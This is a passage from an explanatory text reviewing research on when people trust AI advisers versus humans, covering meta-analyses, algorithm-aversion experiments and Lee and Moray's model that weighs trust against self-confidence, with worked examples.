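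### Trials of chatbots for loneliness

Good advice and kind replies should eventually improve people's lives, but testing this requires a trial that follows people over time. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and MIT, was designed to test whether loneliness and emotional dependence vary with the kind of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and with what people discuss. Comparing chatbots and topics in this way can help a company design a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether a lonely person would be better off using one or phoning somebody.

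In a trial that compared a chatbot with a person, first-year students became less lonely only if they texted another student. This result is a reason not to judge chatbots by how empathic their messages are. But new students have an obvious need to meet other students, so the result may not apply to someone who is housebound or awake at four in the morning. It also may not apply to treatment for depression, which is a different problem from loneliness.

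### Three everyday uses

When a good model reads an expression in a photograph, its answer will probably match what most people would see, and will often be closer to that than one person's guess. This is useful to people who find faces difficult, but much less useful for deciding what a partner or close friend feels, because the photograph doesn't contain what the user knows about them. Models also deserve less trust with video, and particularly with signs of distress. If the answer matters, asking a few people is better than asking the chatbot again, and asking the person in the photograph is better still.

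Caution about machines seems least justified for drafting difficult messages. Models are good at choosing tactful responses, and people feel more heard by AI-written replies when they don't know the source. The user can also fix anything that sounds wrong before sending the draft, so mistakes do little harm. The main risk is that the recipient finds out AI wrote the message and values it less. Asking the chatbot who was to blame and then having it write the message is also risky, since flattering advice made people's own letters less apologetic. Dana would do better to decide whether she owes her colleague an apology before getting help with the wording.

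Relationship decisions are different because the user can't easily check the advice and the chatbot has only one side of the story. A chatbot can still suggest explanations or options Dana hadn't considered, but its agreement is only weak evidence that she was in the right. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she was. If the chatbot always agrees with users who are right, and agrees with 51% of those who are wrong, its agreement should raise her estimate only to about 66%. Criticism would be more informative, provided the chatbot rarely criticises people who are in the right.

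## How large the preference for humans is across many studies

Language models do some social tasks well enough that people who insist on human help will sometimes get worse help. How much they lose depends on how strongly they prefer humans, which varies widely between experiments. Lee's participants trusted a manager far more than an algorithm to evaluate call-centre workers, but Logg and colleagues' participants gave more weight to an algorithm's forecasts of attraction than to other people's.

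A meta-analysis combines many experiments by converting their results to a common scale. The usual scale here is the standardized difference (*d* or *g*), the gap between two average responses divided by their standard deviation. In comparisons of AI with humans, a negative value generally means that people favour the human. Three recent meta-analyses seem to conflict. One found a small average preference for humans, another found a preference for AI under two conditions, and the third found almost no difference in trust.

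### A small average with enormous variation

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people. The average effect was −0.21, a preference for humans. At that size, if one person rates a human helper and another rates an AI, the human gets the higher rating roughly 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

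The average is a poor predictor of any one experiment's result. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of the analysis, a new study could plausibly find an effect from −1.20 (a very strong preference for the human) to 0.78 (a strong preference for the AI). Some of this variation depends on what the researchers compared.

| Feature of the experiment | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| The human is an expert | −0.27 |
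| The human is not an expert | 0.01 |
| The AI has extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| The AI has limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| The AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| The AI performs equally well | −0.23 |
| The AI performs better | −0.11 |
| The task is objective | −0.19 |
| The task is subjective | −0.26 |

About 80% of the effects came from comparisons with a human expert, and the preference for humans disappeared in the rest. The −0.21 therefore mostly reflects a preference for human experts over machines. Dana's friend doesn't fit either category well, because she has no qualifications in reading messages but knows the colleague who wrote this one.

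The difference between objective and subjective tasks in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis could easily be chance. This seems to contradict Castelo and colleagues, who found that calling a task intuitive made people rely on algorithms less. Castelo's method is the better test of whether seeming objective matters, because it changed the description of a single task. Zehnle and colleagues compared experiments that also differed in many other ways, and only 69 of their effects came from subjective tasks. The meta-analysis suggests that how objective a task seems explains little of the variation between published results.

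People responded worst to robots (−0.83, based on only 13 effects), followed by algorithms (−0.24) and AI assistants (−0.22). The preference for humans was stronger in law and public safety (−0.45) and social welfare (−0.40) than in operations and management (−0.12). There was no separate category for personal relationships or emotional support, so the average can't show how people feel about asking a machine for that kind of help.

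The preference for humans has shrunk over time, from −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the newer studies, people's judgements of competence and performance no longer favoured humans (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still did. People may have come to accept that machines are capable without liking them more, or researchers may have switched to tasks that suit machines better. The publications end in 2023, so the trend mostly predates everyday use of chatbots.

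Zehnle and colleagues also argue that resistance to AI is often an artefact of research methods and shrinks as experiments become more realistic. Their figures support this only weakly. The preference for humans was smaller when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14 versus −0.23) and when participants had money at stake (−0.16 versus −0.22), but slightly larger in field settings (−0.25 versus −0.21). None of these differences is individually clearly more than chance.

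The preference for humans was stronger when the same participants responded to both the human and the AI (averaging −0.38) than when each participant saw only one of them (−0.19). Comparing two helpers directly probably makes people think about what the machine lacks. People who can ask either a friend or a chatbot face the same comparison, so experiments that show them only one helper may understate how much they would favour the friend.

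### Capability and personal treatment

In *AI aversion or appreciation*, Qin and colleagues (2025) use a capability–personalization framework to try to predict whether people will prefer AI or a human. Under this framework, people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes an analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated whether AI seemed capable enough in each context and whether the task seemed impersonal. Predicting a product's sales met both conditions. AI recommends films and diagnoses skin cancer about as well as people or better, but those tasks seemed to need personal treatment. Running an experiment with human participants seemed impersonal, but AI didn't seem good enough at it.

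The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* gives these averages after the removal of eight extreme results:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People favoured AI in only one of the four groups, as the framework predicts. The pattern held when Qin and colleagues split the contexts at the median rating and when they kept only the better studies. Results still vary within the group that favoured AI, where 80% of new results should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some experiments would find a preference for humans.

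Logg and colleagues' romance experiment is hard to explain with the framework. Predicting whom somebody will find attractive seems personal, and an algorithm has no obvious advantage at it. If coders saw the task that way, 80% of results should fall between −0.87 and 0.15, but participants favoured the algorithm by 0.44. Perhaps the task seemed less personal because it concerned a stranger. The human advice also came from non-experts, and Zehnle's figures suggest that people have no general preference for non-expert humans.

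Qin and colleagues also tested whether a task's social or analytical character could predict people's preferences equally well. Thirteen coders rated 93 contexts from 1 to 6 for how much logical reasoning and how much emotion they involved. Neither rating helped to identify the contexts in which people preferred AI. Emotion made almost no difference once perceived capability was taken into account. Where AI seemed more capable than humans, the average effect was 0.18 for emotional contexts and 0.07 for unemotional ones, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. Where AI seemed less capable, the averages were −0.50 for emotional contexts and −0.53 for unemotional ones.

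This is evidence against the idea that people want a human whenever a task involves emotions. It is weaker evidence about comfort and advice, because the coders rated whether a context involved emotions, and that could include a frightening diagnosis as well as a quarrel between friends. The articles also date from 2000 to 2022, when few machines could say anything comforting.

There are two reasons to be careful with the framework. The coders, who were not the participants, judged experiments up to two decades old by what AI seemed able to do at the time of coding. People may also disagree about whether the same task is personal. According to MIT Sloan's article, a recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal while applicants see it as very personal. The framework therefore can't classify a task until someone specifies whose view counts.

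"Personal treatment" also covers two worries, that machines lack feeling and that they treat everyone alike. MIT Sloan describes it as a need for "human sensitivity or a personalized approach".

### Partners that perform equally well

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) included only experiments in which the human and the machine did the same job equally well, though they could differ in voice and appearance. Participants had to interact with their partner or imagine doing so, which excluded studies where people only rated a machine's work. In one typical experiment, participants gave an impromptu speech and received feedback from a robot or a person. Both followed the same script, and the person had practised matching the robot's pace.

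Zhou and colleagues analysed 468 effects from 146 studies and kept 23 kinds of response separate. Some of the averages follow.

| Response to the partner | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 |
| Stated trust | −0.11 |
| Taking advice, coordinating and similar adjustments | 0.00 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 |
| Rapport, perceived empathy and similar qualities | −0.16 |
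| Likeability | −0.35 |
| Competence | −0.46 |
| Responsibility for what happens | −0.51 |
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 |

Behavioural trust, as Zhou and colleagues use the term, is close to reliance because it includes depending on a partner when the outcome is uncertain. People showed about equal behavioural trust in humans and machines, and the evidence for no difference is strong. The result for stated trust is less certain. Plausible values for the difference range from −0.23 to 0.01, so people may trust humans slightly more.

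People rate machines as less competent than humans but rely on them just as much, perhaps because different studies measured the two responses. Another possible reason is that competence ratings often cover general intelligence, while reliance depends on whether the partner can do the task. The gap in competence ratings was largest for physical robots and face-to-face meetings, and was no longer statistically reliable when the human and the machine looked alike. A chatbot and a friend who both reply by text are closer to that last case.

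The figures for helping and sharing measure how people treat a partner, not how much help they accept from one. People are much less generous to machines, which is another reason not to treat the money people send in a trust game as a pure measure of trust.

These results are a baseline from before language models became common. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found qualified. Most of the machines ran on fixed rules or older kinds of machine learning, or were secretly controlled by a person. Nearly all the interactions were also one-time, so the results don't show what happens when someone consults the same chatbot for months.

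### Why the averages disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the outcomes measured. Zehnle's average combines feelings, judgements and behaviour. The unweighted average of Zhou and colleagues' 23 figures is −0.20, nearly identical to Zehnle's result. The match is partly luck, because the studies differ and a few responses, such as workload, don't measure preference. But it shows that a small overall preference for humans is compatible with no difference in reliance.

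In Zehnle's data, the preference for humans was strongest when the AI performed worse, so including such comparisons makes people look more averse to machines than they would be if the machines were equally good. Differences in performance can't fully explain the preference, because it was still −0.23 when performance was equal. Participants in many of those experiments only read about the helpers, and being told that two helpers are equally accurate may be less convincing than working with them.

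When people imagined an interaction, they expected the machine to be worse than a human at qualities such as empathy and rapport, by a medium to large amount. In real-time interactions, the difference was no longer reliable. Responsibility followed the same pattern. Similarly, the AI in Shi and colleagues' chats turned out to be more supportive than people had expected. But Zhou and colleagues don't report as robust an effect of imagined scenarios on trust, so these scenarios can't explain the small differences in trust.

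Another reason is that the humans in Zehnle's comparisons were mostly experts, while many of those in Zhou's were members of the research team, other participants or programs presented as people. Participants have more reason to reject a machine when the alternative is an expert than when it is an ordinary stranger.

The meta-analyses are also not fully independent of the experiments they are meant to reconcile. Qin and colleagues' list includes work by Lee, Castelo, Logg, Longoni, and Bigman and Gray. The meta-analyses therefore agree with the framework partly because they include results that had already suggested it.

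### When machines make mistakes

An older theory holds that people at first trust machines more than humans but then judge machines' mistakes more harshly. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments in which nearly 275 students looked for targets in images with help from a human or an automated aid. The students favoured the automated aid in questionnaires, but in practice they were more likely to neglect it than to neglect the human. They preferred their own judgement to either.

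Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that the gap between what students said and what they did arose because people have a "perfect automation" schema, or a general expectation that machines don't make mistakes. Someone who expects a colleague to be wrong now and then can forgive an error, but an error by a supposedly perfect machine suggests that the machine is broken. Other explanations for the gap are possible.

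Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, made a similar argument about forecasts. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used real application data to predict how well past students had done. The measure of success combined grades, the respect of classmates, the prestige of the student's employer and later progress at work, so the task partly involved judging people.

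One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. A second group saw a statistical model's forecasts, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer.

The model was more accurate than people in all five of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The result also held when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so people weren't just defending their own judgement. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

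This is strong evidence about how people choose between imperfect forecasters with money at stake. But participants had to choose one forecaster and couldn't give the model partial weight, so a modest change in confidence could produce a large change in choices. The task was also so hard that the model was often wrong, and participants may have concluded from its errors that it was a bad model when nobody could have done much better.

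### Experts, novices and being assessed

More recent experiments have found that people trust machines less than humans from the start, but that mistakes don't reduce trust in machines more than trust in humans. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, is named for this pattern, in which people trust AI less than human experts throughout. A failure lowers trust in both, and trust recovers in the same way as correct recommendations follow.

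The name comes from three experiments that members of this group ran online in 2020 and 2021, with 823 people in the final samples. Participants assessed loan applications, or estimated either the amount of suspicious tissue in simulated X-rays or the reactive portion of a container's contents at an imaginary chemical plant. They received advice from an AI, a conventional computer program or an experienced colleague, each described as more than 90% reliable. For half of the participants, one of the ten recommendations was obviously wrong.

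On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average trust was 85 for the colleague and 76 for the AI on loans, 83 and 66 on X-rays, and 79 and 67 at the chemical plant. The last result is the most surprising, because estimating the share of orange dots in a picture is a very impersonal task that suits computers. Based on Qin and colleagues' framework, one would expect people to prefer the machine.

The wrong recommendation generally lowered trust, but no more for machines than for the colleague. In the loan experiment, participants followed the AI's advice as closely as the colleague's, despite the difference in stated trust. The researchers excluded 77 people who had followed the obviously wrong advice exactly, because they couldn't tell whether these people were inattentive or too trusting. This may have affected the results by removing some of the people most willing to trust a machine.

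The preference for humans reversed when participants rated how willing they would be to have each kind of helper assess them with nobody else involved. For loans, willingness averaged 3.7 out of 7 for the AI and 2.8 for a human. For X-rays, participants preferred the conventional program to a human (3.1 to 2.2) but rated the AI about the same as a human. For the chemical plant, where they imagined living near a storage site, they preferred the AI to a human (3.3 to 2.4).

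All of these averages are below the middle of the scale, so people didn't want any single assessor to have the final word. They may have hoped that a machine would be free of personal bias, which is a reason to prefer it to a stranger. This hope resembles the wish to avoid judgement that led people in Shi and colleagues' experiments to choose an AI to talk to. This hope conflicts with Lee's finding that people thought a manager fairer than an algorithm at evaluating workers. However, Lee's participants were judging decisions about somebody else, and the algorithm had to assess tone of voice, whereas a loan application is mostly numbers.

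The colleague in these experiments was an expert, which might explain why people trusted the human more than earlier research would suggest. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) tested this by describing the adviser in an X-ray task as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI next and the novice least, and rated their reliability in the same order. Once again, they forgave all three equally after a failure.

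This ordering fits Zehnle's finding that the preference for humans appears only when AI is compared with human experts. It also makes "humans or machines" a poor survey question, since people who picture a doctor will give the opposite answer from those who picture a trainee. It is less clear who counts as an expert on social tasks. A therapist has training, but a close friend has known the person for years, and these X-ray experiments include no one like that friend.

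Kares (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, reports similar results for choosing job applicants and awarding bonuses. People trusted fully automated decisions less than human ones, but trusted a combination of human and machine about as much as a human alone. Some participants saw a shortlist made up mostly of men, which suggested unfair bias, and they reacted the same way whether a human or a machine had produced it.

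The two lines of research may differ because they involve different kinds of error. Rieger and colleagues' advisers made one glaring mistake among many good recommendations, and participants then rated their trust in the advisers. Dietvorst's model was repeatedly wrong, sometimes slightly and sometimes badly, and participants then had to commit to it or abandon it. People might forgive a machine for one mistake but give up on one that never seems to get things exactly right, though none of these experiments tested this directly. The second kind of error is probably more common in social advice, because an interpretation of a message is rarely perfect.

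### Learning which partner to trust

Experience can also lead people to favour a machine. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 975 people who played a version of the trust game. In each round, one player had 10 points and could keep them or invest them with one of two candidates. The player could first send both candidates a question, such as how much they would give back. The chosen candidate received 30 points and returned as many as they liked.

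Players chose between human partners and bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, without being told which were which. In the first experiment, the bots returned an average of 19.1 points, compared with 11.4 from the humans in the same groups, and their promises were more reliable. But players chose humans 45% of the time and bots 41%. They could have spotted most of the bots by their longer messages, but instead they attributed humans' disappointing returns to bots and bots' generous returns to humans.

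In the second experiment, some players saw an icon that identified each candidate as a human or a bot. In the first two rounds, they chose humans 53% of the time and bots 36%. In the second half of the game, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. The same reversal occurred in the third experiment, which lasted 18 rounds instead of 10. Players in the longer game who saw no icons also eventually chose bots more often than humans, but many stopped investing.

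In the early rounds, players also recorded how much they expected each candidate to return. If anything, they expected slightly more from bots (13.7 points) than from humans (12.1 points). So their initial preference for humans didn't come from expecting humans to treat them better. They may have wanted another person to receive the money, or felt uneasy about relying on a bot. Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of gap between generosity and trust.

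Differences in feedback may explain why Dietvorst's participants turned away from a better machine after watching it, while participants in the partner game turned towards one. Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer after each forecast, so even a good forecast could look like a mistake. In the partner game, a return of 19 points was a profit and never looked wrong. The bots were also far more generous than the humans and varied less, which made their advantage easier to notice.

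Players learned because the game showed them, after every round, what both candidates would have returned. Social advice rarely comes with that kind of feedback. If Dana takes the chatbot's advice, she won't find out how asking her friend would have turned out.

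## Weighing trust in the helper against confidence in oneself

Comparing Dana's trust in a friend with her trust in a chatbot may predict which of them she would ask about her colleague's message, but it can't predict whether she would ask at all, because she can also decide for herself what he meant.

John Lee and Neville Moray developed the main model of this decision in research on factory automation. In their model, people use automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the task. Suppose Dana rates her trust in the chatbot at 5 out of 10 and her confidence in reading the message herself at 3. She will probably use the chatbot. Her friend, who rates the chatbot at 8 and herself at 9, will probably rely on her own reading, even though she trusts the chatbot more than Dana does.

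The model can also explain why so many of Jones and colleagues' students followed an adviser they did not trust much, since the students had very little confidence in their own answers.

### The pasteurization plant experiments

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant. (This Lee later reviewed trust research with See, and is not the Lee who studied managers and algorithms.) The operators mainly supervised the plant's three automatic controllers and decided how much of the plant to run by hand. As they worked, they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their manual control.

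Lee and Moray introduced faults that made the plant depart from the operator's settings. If an operator set a control to 100, a 20% fault could produce 80 or 120. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the average fault sizes as 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. Operators in the 1992 experiment met two failures in 50 trials, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021).

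The first experiment examined how trust changes. Lee and Moray fitted an equation in which operators' current trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, depends on their previous trust, faults and how well the plant is performing. The equation implies that, if the plant's performance stayed the same, the largest fault lowered trust by about 3 points in the six-minute interval when it occurred. Trust was still half a point lower in the next interval, after the fault had gone, and the effect shrank after that. If performance also fell, trust fell by about another 0.6 points for every 10 percentage points of performance lost.

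The second and third experiments examined when operators used the automation. The fourth examined what information they looked at, and Lee found that they checked the automation more often when they distrusted it. This is sensible, but it means people may not notice when a machine they trust goes wrong. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew didn't intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

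### How the model predicts use

Lee and Moray's model of automation use is a time-series model, which predicts what someone does now partly from what they did before. In simplified notation, it is:

U(t) = φ × U(t−1) + a × [T(t) − S(t)] + b × B + e(t)

U(t) is the share of the work the operator gives to the automation at time t, and U(t−1) is the share at the previous time step. T is trust in the automation and S is self-confidence. B is the operator's individual bias for or against automation, and e is random variation. The weights φ, a and b set how much each part matters, and the researchers estimate them from the data.

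Operators tend to keep doing what they were doing, but they shift towards the automation when they trust it more than themselves and away from it when they don't. Some also lean towards or away from automation regardless of how they rate their trust and self-confidence.

The following example uses invented weights. Half of the operator's previous use of the automation carries over, each point of difference between trust and self-confidence adds 10 percentage points, and individual bias adds 25. The operator starts with the automation doing 50% of the work, and a fault occurs in the third interval.

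| Interval | Trust (0–10) | Self-confidence (0–10) | Difference | Automation's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | +2 | 70% |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | +2 | 80% |
| 3 (fault) | 4 | 5 | −1 | 55% |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 43% |

In the third interval, the operator trusts the automation less than herself but still leaves it more than half the work, because she had been leaving it 80%. If her ratings stayed the same, its share would eventually settle at 30%. Someone who looked only at the third interval might conclude that her ratings were unrelated to her behaviour.

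Lee found that the model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of the three automatic controllers. It also described their behaviour in the third experiment, which used different faults. These figures are very high for a psychological model, but they measure how well the whole equation fits, including past use. Past use alone can predict a great deal when people tend to leave the controls as they are, so the figures don't measure how much the comparison between trust and self-confidence contributed.

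In the third experiment, operators' estimated biases matched their general attitudes to automation. This suggests that the bias term measures something real and doesn't just absorb whatever the other terms failed to explain.

Subtracting one rating from the other also assumes that a point of trust matters as much as a point of self-confidence. Raeth and Reising, who adapted the model to predict how fighter pilots would share work with a computer, suggested weighting the two separately because they might not matter equally. Subtraction also discards how high the ratings are. A person who rates both herself and the helper 9 gets the same score as a person who rates both 2, although the second person would do better to find another helper.

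### When relying on a helper is the right choice

Lee and Moray's model describes what people do, which may not be what they ought to do. For a question with a right answer, the ideal rule is to rely on the helper when its chance of being right on this case, h, is higher than one's own, s.

Suppose Dana and a chatbot each judge from a message whether a colleague is angry. Dana is right 60% of the time and the chatbot 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chatbot alone is right in 32% of cases (0.8 × 0.4) and Dana alone in 12% (0.6 × 0.2). They therefore disagree in 44% of cases, and the chatbot is right in 73% of those (32/44), so Dana should accept its answer when they disagree.

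The comparison should be specific to the case. Dana may have watched her colleague lose an argument with his manager five minutes before he wrote to her. Her chance of reading this message correctly might then be 90%, and she should keep her own answer even though the chatbot is better on average. General ratings of trust and self-confidence don't measure how these chances change from case to case.

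The rule also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that asking for help has no downside. If an unnecessary apology would be slightly awkward but failing to make a needed one would end a friendship, Dana might sensibly apologise even if she thinks her colleague probably isn't angry.

People can follow Lee and Moray's model perfectly and still break the ideal rule, because the model is based on their beliefs about themselves and the helper, while the rule is based on the actual chances of success. People often misjudge their own ability.

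### Matching faces with an automated system

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, used the difference score in a face-matching task. They asked 160 Americans to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone, then another 40 after seeing a facial recognition system's answer. The researchers truthfully told them that the system was right 95% of the time.

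Before using the system, participants rated their trust in it and their confidence in their own face matching from 0 to 10. Trust averaged 7.5 and self-confidence 5.9. Carragher and colleagues then measured how much of the possible improvement each person made. For example, someone who went from 26 to 33 correct answers out of 40 made half of the possible improvement.

People with higher difference scores improved more, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation was only 0.18 for trust alone and −0.17 for self-confidence alone, so subtracting self-confidence from trust predicted improvement better than either rating did. Still, a correlation of 0.32 leaves about nine tenths of the variation between people unexplained. The much higher figures from the pasteurization plant are compatible with this result because they came from an equation that included past behaviour and individual bias. In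 addition, Carragher and colleagues measured how much people gained from the system, which isn't quite the same as how often they followed it.

The average participant got 82% of the pairs right alone and 91% with help, but would have scored 95% by accepting every answer from the system. Participants also thought the system was more accurate than they were. They estimated that it was right 88% of the time and that they had been right 64% of the time, well below their real score. By those estimates, they should have overruled it only when they felt unusually sure about a particular pair.

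Fifteen participants got all 40 assisted answers right, so they accepted every correct answer from the system and rejected both of its mistakes. But most participants overruled it too often, and they may have expected to. Before the assisted phase, participants predicted that they would score 81.5% with the system's help, although they knew it would score 95% on its own.

On the two pairs that the system got wrong, people who said they trusted it answered an average of 1.06 correctly, compared with 1.33 for people who didn't. Without the wrong advice, both groups had averaged about 1.55 out of 2 on similar pairs. Trust still helped overall because the system was nearly always correct, but trusting a poor system would have done harm.

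Carragher and colleagues also found that people's self-confidence ratings had almost no relationship with how well they matched faces (a correlation of 0.09), but a modest positive relationship with their trust in the system (0.29). The second correlation supports the argument in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that researchers shouldn't treat trust and self-confidence as independent. Some people may give high ratings to everything. Subtracting one rating from the other would remove the effect of that habit, which could be one reason the difference score worked better than either rating alone.

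Matching faces is only loosely a social task. Participants didn't have to work out what anyone felt or wanted, and few would think a computer needs emotions to compare two photographs. The experiment supports the idea that people weigh their trust in a helper against their confidence in themselves, but it doesn't show that they do this in the same way when they need advice about a friend.

### Confidence in a particular answer

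A person's confidence changes from question to question, and under the ideal rule she takes this into account. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) tested whether people do this. Their 112 participants read short profiles, including age, education and job, and predicted whether each person earned more than $100,000 a year. They gave a first answer and rated their confidence in it, saw a statistical model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. Some also saw how confident the model was.

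Papantonis and Belle chose profiles so that half were easy for people and half were hard, and did the same for the model. Each participant therefore saw an equal number of cases in all four combinations of high and low confidence for the person and the model. The model was right on 75% of the cases and people were about as accurate, so neither was the obvious one to follow every time.

Participants said they relied on the model 7.8% less when they were confident than when they were unsure. Reported reliance was 2.4% higher when the model was confident, an effect about a third as large. These figures come from ratings of how much participants felt they had relied on the model, which may differ from how much they actually did.

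Accuracy improved mainly when the person was unsure and the model was confident, which is when the ideal rule most clearly favours the model. When the person was confident and the model wasn't, seeing its prediction made virtually no difference. Among participants who saw the model's confidence without any further information, Papantonis and Belle found this pattern only when they took people's own confidence into account. Without it, they found that the group improved overall, but not clearly on either the model's confident predictions or its unconfident ones.

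The subtraction leaves out the possibility that self-confidence also affects how people come to trust a helper. In a 2024 online experiment, 98 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, with recommendations from an automated system. Over 300 images, the system's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People rated their trust and self-confidence after every ten images but never learned whether an answer was correct.

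Trust declined in both groups, even when the system was improving. In a second experiment, trust rose when the system started at 70% reliability, so a very poor start may be hard to overcome. In both experiments, trust followed the system's actual reliability more closely when self-confidence was higher. People who feel able to do the task may be better at noticing whether the helper is doing it well.

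Williams and colleagues found in 2023 that trust predicted whether people used an automated system when their self-confidence was high, but that the relationship was weaker when it was low. This complicates the idea that confidence just cancels out trust. In Lee and Moray's equation, an extra point of trust has the same effect on everyone. But trust may matter less for people with little confidence, because they need the help whether or not they trust its source. This kind of reluctant reliance may have occurred in the 2024 experiment, where people with the improving system became more accurate as its advice got better, even though their trust in it fell.

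### Habit, effort, control and responsibility

Lee and Moray's model includes habit, but habit still limits what the difference score can predict. Someone who has asked a chatbot about every awkward message for six months may keep asking after losing faith in its answers. Yazan and colleagues' participants also checked a chatbot's facts mostly out of habit.

The difference score, trust minus self-confidence, doesn't include effort. Effort can deter people from asking a human expert they trust or lead them to use a machine they distrust. Raeth and Reising estimated that a pilot flying a whole F-15E fighter jet mission without a second crew member would face 160% of a manageable workload. That pilot would have to hand some of the work to a computer, no matter how low the difference score was.

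People may also want to stay in control even when they expect the helper to do better. According to Papantonis and Belle, de Vries and colleagues found in 2003 that people have a basic bias towards trusting their own abilities over automation. If so, someone with a difference score of zero may be more likely to keep the task than to hand it over. The face-matching results are consistent with such a bias, but participants may also have overruled the system because they felt sure about particular pairs.

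People may want more control in personal matters. Dana may think a chatbot would write a better apology than she could, but still prefer to write it herself so that it is hers.

Expecting blame for a bad decision could make people rely on advice more or less. An employee may ask for advice she doesn't need so that someone else shares the blame, or refuse good advice from a chatbot because having followed it would be a poor excuse for a mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that people hold machines less responsible than humans for outcomes, so a human adviser is probably more useful for sharing blame. None of the tests of the difference score described here varied who would answer for a mistake, so they can't show how much responsibility affects reliance.

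### Does self-confidence reduce human advice-taking too?

Lee and Moray studied machines, but subtracting self-confidence from trust can also be applied to human helpers. If confident people ignore advice from any source, their low reliance on a chatbot is weak evidence of their attitude to AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared human and AI advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They usually then saw a recommendation and could change their answer.

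The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn described each as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They assigned correct and incorrect recommendations at random, so the descriptions did not indicate whether a particular recommendation was right.

The researchers used each participant's score on five practice questions as a proxy for confidence, rather than asking participants how confident they were. Participants had learned whether their practice answers were right. The average score was 2.65, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so much of the difference between high and low scorers was probably luck. This makes the score a poor measure of skill, but it may still have affected confidence, because participants who guessed correctly were also told they were right.

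People who had done better in practice switched their answers less often, whether the advice came from AI or a human. Each extra correct practice answer lowered the rate of switching by 1.1 percentage points with AI advice and 0.8 points with human advice. Judging by the published standard errors, the difference between these effects could easily be due to chance. Both effects are small, and all the factors in the main analysis together explained only about 2% of the variation in switching.

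The well-trained human analyst was an exception. People switched about 24% of the time after this analyst's advice, whether they had done well or badly in practice. With AI advice, the rate fell from over 25% among people who got every practice question wrong to 18% among those who got them all right. Even when the AI was well trained, top scorers switched only about 20% of the time. Doing well in practice made people less willing to listen to an AI or a human still in training, but apparently not to a well-trained human.

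Horowitz and Kahn's exception fits the evidence that people prefer human experts, rather than humans in general, to machines. But it appeared with only one of four kinds of adviser in a single experiment, and recognising aircraft is a skill most people know they lack, whereas few would think they lack the skill to understand a colleague.

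## What happens when people misjudge their own ability

Suppose Dana correctly judges whether a colleague is angry in 60% of his messages but thinks she gets 80% right. She knows that a chatbot gets 70% right. Under the ideal rule, she should accept its answer whenever they disagree, but she rejects it every time because she overrates herself. Over 100 messages, she gets 60 right instead of 70.

If their mistakes are unrelated, Dana and the chatbot disagree on 46 of the 100 messages. By rejecting the chatbot's answers, she gets 18 of those 46 right instead of the 28 she would get right by accepting them. Overestimating her own accuracy also makes the chatbot look worse to her than it is. If she really got 80% right, a chatbot that disagreed with her that often could be right only about 57% of the time. Unless she finds out who was angry, she may decide that the 70% figure was too high and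 trust the chatbot less the longer she uses it.

Suppose Dana's friend gets 80% right but thinks she gets only 60%, so she accepts the chatbot's answer on all 38 messages where they disagree. She was right on 24 of those and the chatbot on 14, so she ends up with 70 right answers instead of 80. Dana loses the same number by overrating herself.

A misjudgement does harm here only when the helper's accuracy lies between a person's actual accuracy and her own estimate of it. If the friend thought she was right 95% of the time, for example, she would be mistaken but would still do well to keep her own answers.

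### The Dunning–Kruger effect

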